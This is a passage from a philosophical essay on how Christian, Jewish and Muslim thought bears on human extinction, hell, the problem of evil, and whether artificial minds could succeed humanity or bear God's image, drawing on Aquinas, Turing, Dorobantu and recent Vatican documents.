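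Riedener reaches this conclusion through the doctrine of double effect, which he traces to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. A man may fight off an attacker if he intends to save his own life and merely foresees that the attacker will die. But the good he intends must also be in proportion to the harm he foresees, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it. Riedener compares humanity to a professor who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting on time. She doesn't want to hit anybody, but punctuality isn't worth the risk, and she could have left earlier. Likewise, dangerous technologies may promise great benefits, but he thinks we could keep nearly all of these benefits while taking much more care.

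Aquinas creates a difficulty for this argument. He wrote that bad consequences don't make an act worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom, and extinction might be an unlikely result of any particular experiment. Riedener thinks Aquinas was wrong about this because he lacked the concept of expected value. If one in twenty stones thrown off a cliff kills a passer-by, you shouldn't throw them.

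The argument is strongest when applied to people who create the risk. A laboratory that makes viruses more contagious has a strict duty to be careful, however much its staff give to famine relief. But a schoolteacher who donates to a campaign against such research is protecting people from a risk that others create, which looks much more like charity. Riedener avoids this problem by asking what humanity, which does create the risk, should do as a single agent. But individuals like the teacher still have to choose between donating to the campaign and donating to famine relief.

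Even for the laboratory, a strict duty allows some risk. Under the doctrine of double effect, we must compare the good we intend with the harm we foresee, so Christians still have to decide how much risk a new vaccine is worth. There are also limits on how they may reduce that risk. On Riedener's account, they may not kill an innocent scientist whose work endangers everyone, though a utilitarian might have to.

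### If the dead rise

Christians, Muslims and many Jews believe that God will raise the dead. If he does, a virus that killed everyone would end human life on Earth without permanently ending anyone's existence. The review *Christians and effective altruism* argues that for Christians, the end of humanity as we know it is the beginning of a world of infinite goodness. Christians who care about the long term might therefore do better to preserve the Church, or to save money and give it away in later centuries, than to work on preventing extinction.

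Yet believers who expect the dead to rise still usually think murder is a serious offence. A murdered father misses his daughter's childhood, and she grows up without him. They may meet again after death, but they will still have missed those years together. Some good things also seem possible only in this life, such as nursing the sick, which requires illness, and courage, which requires something to fear.

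Extinction would also mean that many people would never exist, either on Earth or in heaven. Jesus says that the risen do not marry, and Christians have generally inferred that they will have no children. If so, extinction would fix the number of human beings for ever. On the total view, this makes extinction far worse than it would be without an afterlife, because the world loses 10¹⁷ eternal lives rather than 10¹⁷ earthly ones. On a person-affecting view, belief in resurrection makes extinction less bad, because the people who die do not lose everything.

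Aquinas had a reason to resist the total view's conclusion. He thought God had fixed exactly how many people would be saved, and that the heavens would stop turning once that number was complete. If so, history can't end too early for anyone God means to save. This may comfort people who believe in predestination, but the last generation could still suffer horribly.

### When eternal life has infinite value

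Miksa (2025), in *Defeating the Problem of Evil with Evil*, argues that if even one person freely chose salvation and enjoyed everlasting bliss, that good would outweigh any finite amount of suffering. If so, the deaths of 8 billion people may look trivial compared with one person's eternal bliss.

Expected utility theory fails if a believer gives infinite value to any future in which somebody is saved. A future in which humanity dies out tomorrow then has the same value as one with 10¹⁷ more happy lives on Earth, because adding a finite number to infinity leaves it unchanged. Weighting the outcomes by probability doesn't help, since even a thousandth of infinity is infinite. The theory therefore can't rank a good harvest above a nuclear war, or give us a reason to treat a child's leukaemia. Treating the child does matter, so we should conclude that this is a bad way to compare outcomes.

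One could compare the chances of salvation first and use earthly goods only to break ties. Preventing extinction would then be worthwhile if it left everyone's chance of heaven unchanged. But even a tiny increase in someone's chance of heaven would outweigh any earthly good. Preaching a sermon that raised one listener's chance by one in a trillion would be better than saving a thousand people from drowning, assuming the rescue didn't affect their chances of heaven.

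Comparing futures year by year gives more sensible results. Suppose everyone who dies goes to heaven. If humanity ended now, heaven would hold the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. If humanity lasted another billion years, heaven would eventually hold about a million times as many. Both futures contain infinite happiness, but from some date onwards the longer history contains more happiness every year. On this method, eternal life makes earthly history more important, because a longer history adds more people to heaven.

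### Whether the risk of hell should come first

The philosopher Eric Sampson argues that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have overlooked a risk worse than extinction. Trillions of people might go to hell forever because they rejected the true religion. He calls this religious catastrophe in a summary of his paper that AgentMa (2025) posted as *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*.

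Sampson argues that extinction would be only finitely bad, whereas the suffering in hell would be infinite or grow without limit. He also thinks hell is at least as probable as some of the disasters that worry longtermists. About 57% of people are Christians or Muslims. In a 2020 survey, 18.83% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God, and Sampson supposes that a third of them believe in hell, which would be about 6% of all philosophers. For comparison, he cites estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics.

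He argues that secular longtermists face a dilemma, not that anyone should believe in God for the sake of a reward. Longtermists can either support work that might keep people out of hell, such as by paying missionaries, or ignore hell. But if they ignore it, he thinks they must also ignore most of the risks they now work on.

Sampson answers several objections. Even if the damned simply cease to exist, he says, they would still miss an eternity of bliss. He also says we can't be certain that a good God wouldn't send anyone to hell. Some people refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes control their lives, but he says the probability of hell isn't tiny.

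This last claim is doubtful. As Cody Fenwick points out in a comment on the summary, even if philosophers are sceptical on average, the 6% who believe in hell may not be especially sceptical. Also, the share of people who believe something isn't the probability that it's true. Fenwick adds that Jesus may have meant a final punishment rather than an endless one, and that people might invent stories about hell to control others.

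Fenwick also objects that promoting the wrong religion might send more people to hell. This is a good objection to converting people from one religion to another. Suppose Christianity and Islam each have a 5% chance of being true and condemning everyone outside the faith. A Muslim who becomes a Christian swaps one 5% risk of hell for another. But an atheist who joins either religion removes one risk and keeps the other, so the effects don't cancel out. They might cancel out if God punished false worship more severely than honest doubt, but it is hard to know how likely that is.

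Another reader, Ozzie Gooen, invents a religion in which an infinite number of people go to hell whenever one person sins. Hardly anyone would believe in this religion, but if infinite stakes justify acting on small probabilities, it seems to deserve attention too. Sampson could say that its probability is small enough to ignore, but he would then need to explain where the threshold lies and why familiar religions are above it.

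Treating extinction as only finitely bad is also problematic, because if we may live for ever after death, so may future generations. Suppose a programme reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 10¹⁷ future people at stake, it adds 100 billion people on average. If 60% of them go to heaven and 40% to hell, the programme adds 60 billion people to heaven and 40 billion to hell. If 40% go to heaven and 60% to hell, it adds 40 billion to heaven and 60 billion to hell.

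| What happens to future people after death | What extinction would do, on the total view |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Prevent 10¹⁷ earthly lives |
| All go to heaven | Prevent 10¹⁷ lives of endless happiness |
| Most go to hell | Prevent more endless misery than endless happiness |

We therefore can't simply rank hell as a greater concern than extinction, because whether extinction would be good or bad depends partly on how many people go to hell. Someone who believed that most people were damned might even agree with Benatar that there should be no more births. Christians who find this appalling can reply, as the reviewer in *Christians and effective altruism* does, that God has commanded them both to spread the gospel and to help the poor, so they aren't allowed to give up one because more is at stake in the other.

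### "If God permits it, it is for the best"

Some believers would take comfort in the thought that if God did let humanity die out, it would be for the best. They might argue as follows.

1. God permits an evil only if he has a good enough reason.
2. His reason is always that the world is better with the evil than without it.

So if God permits human extinction, it is for the best.

Most theists accept the first premise. The second is much less secure, because it can be good to permit something even though it would be better if it didn't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a parent who could force her child to do his homework but lets him decide, so that he learns responsibility. If he does nothing and gets a terrible mark, the mark isn't for the best, because it would have been better if he had chosen to do the work.

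God might have made us responsible for our own survival. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) develops the idea that apparently natural evils occur because other creatures neglected a task God gave them, much as children suffer when their parents are negligent. Whatever the merits of this theory, nobody thinks parental neglect is for the best. *Deontological sceptical theism proved* emphasises that God may also have reasons not to intervene that have nothing to do with making the world better. He might, for instance, have promised not to.

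A more cautious believer may say only that extinction could be for the best in a way we can't understand. Sceptical theists think that our failure to see why God would permit an evil gives us little or no reason to conclude that he has no justification. A doctor who drops a needle on the floor and sees no bacteria on it shouldn't conclude that it is clean, because she wouldn't see bacteria even if they were there. Michael Bergmann argues that we similarly have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all that exist. We also don't know all the ways in which permitting an evil might be necessary for some good.

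Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, object that this would ruin ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose you could stop a man from releasing a deadly virus by locking a door. You see an excellent reason to lock it and no reason not to, so you conclude that you should. But if we can't infer that there are no hidden goods just because we see none, you can't rule out that some great good depends on your leaving the door open, and you have no more reason to lock it than to leave it open.

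They compare this to choosing breakfast. Eating Weetbix could somehow decide the next election, but we sensibly treat the chance as negligible. If we refused to assign it any probability, we couldn't reason our way to a choice. A thorough sceptical theist can't say that the unknown benefits of locking the door cancel out those of leaving it open, because that is a judgement about their probabilities, which the sceptical theist thinks we are in no position to make.

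The usual religious reply is that God has told us to protect people, so we needn't work out all the consequences. In their *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy report a defence of this general kind, which appeals to background beliefs that theists are very likely to hold. They had conceded in their original paper that a revelation from God could make it reasonable to intervene, but they pointed out that sceptical theism was supposed to rely only on the limits of human knowledge, not on such beliefs. Other critics ask how a sceptical theist can trust a revelation, since God might have some unknown reason to deceive us.

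Almeida and Oppy's objection seems strong against anyone who believes that hidden goods make every overall judgement impossible. It is weaker against a believer who claims only that God may have reasons for not intervening. Such a believer can be sure that we should prevent a harm without knowing why God doesn't prevent it.

Even if whatever God permits is for the best, this doesn't help someone decide whether to prevent human extinction, because if she prevents it, God will have permitted humanity's survival too.

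### "If God permits it, humans are disposable to him"

A more bitter response to extinction would be that God never valued us much. According to this argument, someone who lets a thing perish when he could easily save it must not think its loss matters much. God could easily save humanity, so if he let it perish, humans would be disposable to him.

Letting a thing perish doesn't show that someone cares little about it, because they may have other reasons not to save it. A mother may love her grown-up son more than anything and still not stop him from climbing a dangerous mountain. God already lets every person die, and believers don't conclude that he cares about none of them, so it would be odd to conclude this only when the last few died.

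But believers should take another version of the argument more seriously. If God let everyone die for the sake of some larger plan, and gave the victims nothing in return, he would seem to be treating them as fungible. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams argued in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) that a good God must be good to each person who suffers terribly, and not merely make a good world that includes their suffering. She thought God could do this only if those people had a life after death in which their suffering became part of something they were glad of.

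The Book of Job illustrates the difficulty. God allows Satan to kill Job's seven sons and three daughters. At the end, God gives Job twice as many sheep, camels, oxen and donkeys as before, and seven more sons and three more daughters. Many readers find this horrifying, because new children can't make up for dead ones. Some commentators suggest that God doubles the animals but not the children because the first ten children are still alive with God and, unlike the animals, could not be replaced.

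If the dead rise, God could let *Homo sapiens* disappear from the Earth without treating any human being as disposable. It is much harder to see how he could have cared about each person if death is permanent. Either way, allowing extinction would not imply that he regards the species as disposable, since he might regret its end and still have good reason to allow it.

### Whether extinction would be evidence against God

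Many people already think there is too much suffering for God to exist. Law (2009), in *Chapter Three*, explains that the amount of evil matters because a good God might allow some evil for the sake of a greater good, but surely no more than that good required. Human extinction might seem to be the clearest case of excessive evil.

An event is evidence against God to the extent that it is less likely if God exists than if he doesn't. Suppose someone is 50% confident that God exists. She thinks humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself this century if there is no God and a 5% chance if there is. If she learned that humanity was about to destroy itself, her confidence should fall to 20%. If she thought God had promised to prevent this, she might lower the 5% to 0.1%, and her confidence should then fall to about 0.5%. So extinction would be very strong evidence against a God who had made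 that promise, but only moderate evidence against one who hadn't.

The deaths alone would add little to the evidence against God. The 8 billion people alive today will all die within about 120 years anyway, and around 100 billion have died already. A believer who can reconcile God's goodness with all those deaths shouldn't be shaken merely because the last 8 billion came early. Almeida and Oppy imagine a far worse case, in which we discover trillions of intelligent beings living in unrelieved misery on a billion other planets in our galaxy, and the same in millions of other galaxies. They think it would be absurd to deny that this was any evidence against the existence of a perfect being. Most of us would agree, and by the same standard a billion years of human misery would be stronger evidence against God than a quick extinction.

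But extinction would remove some of the usual explanations of evil. Believers often say that suffering teaches people compassion or prompts them to build a better society. If nobody survived, no later generation could benefit, so the good could come only in another life. Most theists would also find an asteroid that no one could have deflected harder to explain than a nuclear war, even if it killed people more gently, because only the war could be explained by God letting us misuse our freedom.

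Defenders of the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that neither a kind nor a cruel creator is responsible for life as we find it, would not be surprised by either disaster. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and if the hypothesis is true, we have no reason to expect ours to be an exception. However, only the last survivors could draw any conclusion from our extinction.

### "If there is no God, humans are disposable"

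Some people fear that only God could make humans irreplaceable. If they are right and God doesn't exist, an equally happy population of some other kind would be just as good.

The weak point is the claim that only God could give us such worth. Kant and Regan thought individual people have a worth that no one may trade away, and Cohen and Frick thought a valuable thing can deserve preserving even if something equally good could replace it. None of them based these views on God's existence. Riedener also writes, in the abstract of *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), that his reasons should convince anyone who sees humanity as "immensely valuable yet fallen and fragile", religious or not.

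A believer might answer that secular philosophers rely on values inherited from religion, and that our attachment to humanity is only a feeling unless God shares it. But we can ask why God loves us. If he loves us because we are worth loving, our worth doesn't come from his love, and an atheist can recognise it too. If we have worth only because he loves us, then love can give its object a worth it would otherwise lack, and it is not obvious why God's love could do this when a parent's could not.

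The total view makes lives replaceable whether or not God exists. William Paley, an eighteenth-century clergyman and utilitarian, thought God wanted us to promote happiness. If God cared only about total happiness, he would have no reason to prefer human happiness to anyone else's.

Extinction would be worse in one respect if God does not exist. If nobody will raise the dead, everyone who dies in a catastrophe loses everything, and no later happiness can make up for that loss. The blog post *MSLN Reasons to Oppose X-Risks* (2021) observes that without God, we can't count on anyone else to help prevent extinction.

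## Artificial successors and the belief that humans are made in God's image

Riedener's case against extinction leaves artificial successors aside, but at the end of his paper he considers the possibility that humans turn into a non-human AI and leave mankind behind. He asks whether we would miss the purpose God gave us, because our species had not survived, or fulfil it, because we had perfected our ingenuity. He also asks whether this would be pride or a proper use of our natural abilities, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect form of reason. He leaves these questions for another occasion.

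### How a Thomist might answer

Aquinas held that the soul is what makes a particular body a living human being, not a pattern that someone could copy from a brain to a computer. If engineers scanned a woman's brain, destroyed it and ran the copy, he would say that she had died and that the machine was something new. So on his view, machines can replace humans, but humans can't turn into machines.

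Aquinas thought our final end was to know God, and that each person reaches it or misses it individually. A father who left school at twelve doesn't complete his education when his daughter graduates. In the same way, a machine that knew God better than we do would have reached its own end, not ours. The last humans might still reach theirs if they died at peace with God, although humanity would no longer fulfil its collective duty to have children.

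Making a new mind need not be an act of pride, since parents do it when they have children. But anyone who decides that humans should give way to the new mind is deciding which kinds of creature should exist, and Riedener, following Aquinas, reserves decisions of life and death for God.

Aquinas answers the last question most clearly. He thought God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could represent his goodness adequately. In an early commentary he wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but that it is better to have both than only one. On this view, a higher form of reason would improve creation by joining us rather than replacing us. Like Frick's argument, this requires only that some humans survive, so it leaves open how much of the future should be theirs.

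### One machine and three readings of the image

In Genesis 1:27, God creates humans in his image, but the text doesn't explain what the image is. Theologians have understood it as a capacity such as reason, as the task of looking after the world, or as a relationship with God. Suppose the last humans die peacefully and a machine they built survives them. It is conscious, reasons well, acts for moral reasons, and tends the forests and rivers. Whether the machine is in God's image depends on which of these interpretations is right.

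Augustine located the image of God in reason, which sets humans apart from other animals. Aquinas agreed and held that angels bear the image too, so on this reading it is not exclusively human. An artificial successor seems to qualify, provided it can know and love God, but brilliance at physics alone would not be enough.

The capacity reading seems to exclude newborn babies and people in comas, because they can't reason. Its defenders usually reply that these people share a nature that includes reason, even if they can't use it. It is unclear how this reply applies to machines. If a machine's design counts as its nature, then a broken copy of a reasoning machine would also be in God's image, even if it could do nothing.

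Many biblical scholars prefer to see the image of God as a task. In ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia, people called their king the image of a god, and Genesis seems to extend this royal title to everyone, because God immediately gives humans rule over the animals. *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (Dorobantu, 2021) calls this the functional interpretation, on which humans are God's representatives in the created world. But a representative has to be appointed, so an artificial successor wouldn't become one merely by taking over this task, even if it did the work better than we did, just as a neighbour doesn't inherit a dead man's land by farming it well.

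The Quran has a similar idea of humans as God's deputies. In 2:30, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on Earth. The word can mean either "deputy" or "successor". The angels object that humans will cause corruption and shed blood, whereas angels praise God. God answers that he knows what they do not. The historian al-Tabari records an early tradition that the jinn, spirits made from fire, had lived on Earth before us and lost it after shedding blood there.

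Humans are themselves successors in this tradition, so a defender of replacement could find some support in it. But God chose humans over the angels, even though the angels behaved better than humans would. A machine's better behaviour therefore wouldn't show that God had appointed it in our place.

The Swiss theologian Karl Barth held that the image of God consists in our being creatures whom God addresses and who can answer him, not in a quality humans have. This reading can include a newborn baby, since God can call someone who can't yet reply. It can also include a machine, but only if God calls it, and we couldn't tell whether he had by examining the machine. Even a machine that prayed might do so only because its makers had trained it on prayers.

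Jewish writers have discussed an artificial man for much longer. In the Talmudic tractate *Sanhedrin*, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. In a ruling published in 1712, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a man could count towards the ten needed for Jewish communal prayer. He cited a saying in favour, that the works of the righteous are their offspring, but decided against counting him, reasoning that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a man who could serve that purpose.

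Ashkenazi also explained why Rabbi Zeira had not committed murder. Genesis 9:6 forbids shedding human blood because God made humans in his image, and the Hebrew can be read as protecting only a human formed inside another human. Our machine could answer Rabbi Zeira, but it would fail Ashkenazi's test, as would any successor made in a factory. But Adam was not formed inside another human either, so the test is hard to accept as a general account of what it means to be made in God's image.

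### Whether God could give a machine a soul

Many believers think that a machine would lack a soul and that no engineer could supply one. In August 1950, Pope Pius XII wrote in *Humani Generis* that Catholics must believe God creates each soul directly. Two months later, the mathematician Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed a test of whether a machine can think. One objection Turing considered was that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines.

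Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in theological terms. He thought the objection placed a serious limit on God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if he wished, though we might expect him to do so only once a mutation had given the elephant a suitable brain. The same could be true of a machine. In Turing's view, people who build thinking machines would be no more guilty of usurping God's power than parents are, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

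A follower of Aquinas would object to describing machines as mansions for souls. If a soul is what makes a body alive, it couldn't occupy a computer as a lodger occupies a house. If God gave a soul to the matter in a computer, that matter would become a living creature and would no longer be a machine. This may be right, but it matters little for replacement, because a living creature with a soul would be an excellent candidate for a successor, whatever we called it and wherever it was built.

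A better reply is that even if God could give an AI a soul, that is no evidence that he has. Christians who believe that every baby has a soul think God chooses to create one whenever humans conceive a child. They have no similar reason to think he does so whenever a company switches on a new model. Muslims have a further reason for caution, because God says in Quran 17:85 that the spirit is his own affair and that people know very little about it.

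Turing therefore seems right that the soul is not an obstacle in principle, but it remains a large one in practice for anyone who thinks that only beings with souls can have lives that matter as ours do. A government that handed the world to machines, trusting that God had given them souls, would be putting God to the test.

### A God who became human

Christians believe that God became a human being in Jesus, not a rational creature in general. Aquinas thought human nature was suitable because humans, unlike animals, can know and love God, and because they needed rescuing from sin. The fallen angels had sinned too, but he thought they were beyond repentance. The New Testament letter to the Hebrews also says that Christ came to help Abraham's descendants, not angels.

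On the Christian account, God passed over minds far greater than ours and became human. This seriously challenges the view that a more intelligent being would have a better claim to our place in God's purposes. Christians also believe that Christ rose bodily and is still human, so human nature can't be a stage that God has left behind.

This doesn't mean God could never become anything else. Aquinas thought a divine person who had taken on one created nature could take on another. Kawuki Mukasa, a retired priest writing in The Anglican, suggests that God might be present in the histories of other intelligent beings in ways analogous but not identical to the Incarnation. If he is right, artificial minds could have their own place in God's purposes without humans losing theirs.

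The Incarnation is a weaker argument for keeping humans on Earth. If the dead rise, humans will be with God forever, even if only machines live here in the meantime. A Christian could therefore be certain that nothing will take humanity's place with God but unsure whether anything might take our place on Earth.

### The midwife proposal

Some futurists believe humanity's purpose is to help bring a higher intelligence into the world, a view Dorobantu calls the midwife proposal. On this view, the universe is striving to become intelligent, and humans become disposable once machines surpass us because our purpose is complete.

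His main examples are the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the scientist James Lovelock. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that we would merge with machines around 2045. The resulting beings would spread through space, turning "dumb" matter into intelligence. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock expected electronic beings to surpass us. He thought they would think about 10,000 times as fast as we do, so we would seem as slow to them as plants seem to us.

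Lovelock thought these beings would keep us alive because living things help to keep the Earth cool. Dorobantu finds this unconvincing because the Sun won't overheat the Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and because machines that needed living things might keep every species except humans, who have done the most to warm the planet.

The proposal resembles some modern Christian thought. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, described humankind as "evolution becoming conscious of itself". The German Jesuit Karl Rahner thought that matter naturally tends to develop towards spirit, and that this development reached its height in humans. Lovelock similarly thought the universe first became aware of itself in us.

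Dorobantu argues that the likeness is superficial. In the Christian accounts, humans can't complete the world alone, and God works with them throughout. Dumitru Stăniloae, a Romanian Orthodox theologian, thought the world should become spiritual so that God and humans could meet in it through love, whereas Kurzweil and Lovelock want a universe full of intelligence but don't explain what it would be for. They also regard humans as something to improve on, while the image of God and the Incarnation imply that humans are "in a way enough".

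A religious believer could accept the midwife proposal and remove the first two differences by holding that God is guiding evolution towards machines and wants their love as well as ours. Dorobantu's case then depends on the claim that humans are enough. He quotes the theologian Christopher Fisher, who argues that once creatures existed who could consciously relate to God, no further evolutionary step was needed.

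But most Christians think God didn't need humans either and created us freely. On the traditional view, the angels already knew him. So the fact that God doesn't need to take a further step doesn't show that he won't.

Fisher's argument shows why a further step would not make humans redundant. If God made humans for their own relationship with him, they keep that purpose even if something more intelligent appears. Teilhard also expected people to become more distinct as they drew closer to God, so even in his account of cosmic progress, they are not a stage to be discarded.

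The midwife proposal also has non-theological problems. If the universe favoured intelligence, we might expect to see signs of it elsewhere, but astronomers have found none. Kurzweil answers that we happen to be the first. Dorobantu replies that this would be an astonishing coincidence in a universe that was going to produce countless intelligent species. The proposal also requires the machines to be conscious, because a universe full of unconscious calculation would not have woken up.

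He also considers the proposal morally dangerous. If progress towards superintelligence were the purpose of everything, people might judge each human life by how much it contributed. Someone who refused to merge with a machine could come to seem wicked. He accepts that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock intends this, but it follows naturally from treating people as means to a cosmic goal.

### What the Vatican has said

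In January 2025, Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The note draws on all three readings of the image, describing humans as rational, called to care for creation, and made to share in God's life through knowledge and love. It also insists that a person is body and soul together, so the body shares in the image too. It therefore rejects the hope of escaping the body through technology, a hope it attributes to both transhumanists and posthumanists.

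The note's strongest point against replacement is that a person's worth "does not depend on possessing specific skills". The dicasteries write that this worth remains intact in an unborn child or someone who is unconscious. If so, the worth of humans and machines cannot be ranked by ability, and a machine that did everything better than we do would not be worth more than we are.

It doesn't show that a machine couldn't have such worth. For that, the dicasteries rely on claims about what machines lack. Some of these claims concern present technology, such as their statement that AI "cannot currently" reproduce moral discernment. Others are meant to hold permanently. In a footnote, they say that even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be "functional", meaning it would carry out tasks without the understanding that belongs to a whole person.

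This amounts to denying that the machine in our example could exist. Anyone who agrees has no reason to consider machines as successors. The note does not address what place such a machine would have in God's purposes if this denial is wrong.

The dicasteries also warn against treating AI as a greater being with whom we might share our responsibilities. They call it idolatry to put an artefact in God's place, and argue that people who did this would really be worshipping humanity, because humans made the artefact.

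Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick writes that Leo thinks that AI is not inherently evil but can't replace what is valuable about humans, and that we must not regard it as a replacement for God.

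Kaebnick quotes a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, who told *The New York Times* that AI "displaces God". Kaebnick answers that nothing would become good merely because an AI chose it, so we would still have to ask whether its choices were good. The same reply works against anyone who would accept human extinction because a superintelligence had decided on it.

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published earlier in 2026 by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, addresses the hope of going beyond humanity. The Xaverian Missionaries, in a notice of the same name, quote its claim that there can be no "trans" or "post" that the newness of Christ has not already included. Dorobantu makes a similar point about *theosis*, the Orthodox belief that people can become as closely united with God as a creature can be while remaining themselves. These Christians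 agree with Kurzweil that humans should rise above their present limits, but they expect God to raise us and expect us to remain human.

### Making room for other minds

Some Christians are more willing to welcome artificial minds. The Lutheran theologian Anne Foerst, who worked with robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *God in the Machine* (2004) that robots might one day belong to the community of persons. She thought that we become persons through our relationships with God and one another, and that we have often wrongly excluded people from that community.

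Mukasa goes further in another article in The Anglican, where he compares the arrival of human-level AI to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. He argues that for centuries we have treated our intelligence as the mark of our likeness to God, and that we will have to give up that claim once other minds can reason and make moral decisions. He thinks humans may not be the only bearers of God's image. He also fears that if we dismiss a machine capable of moral choice because it isn't human, we will repeat the exclusions of slavery and colonialism.

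Mukasa's comparison with Copernicus is a little misleading. The Earth lost nothing when astronomers stopped placing it at the centre, but a species could lose a great deal by giving up its planet. Mukasa doesn't ask us to do that. He says he doesn't want to erase humanity, and he describes us as stewards, companions and "ancestors in a lineage" that may continue far beyond us. The image of ancestors allows for succession, since ancestors usually die before their descendants inherit, but companions have to be alive at the same time.

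Christians have long disputed whether one people can take another's place in God's purposes. For centuries, most taught that the Church had replaced Israel as God's chosen people. Many churches have since rejected this teaching, partly because of Paul's letter to the Romans. Paul compares the Gentiles who joined God's people to wild branches grafted onto an olive tree, and warns them not to boast over the natural branches. He adds that God's gifts and calling are irrevocable.

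Paul was writing about Jews and Gentiles, not species, and he says that God has broken some of the natural branches off the olive tree, though God can graft them in again. But his reasoning suggests how a Christian might welcome an artificial mind that God had called. It could join God's people without humans having to die out.
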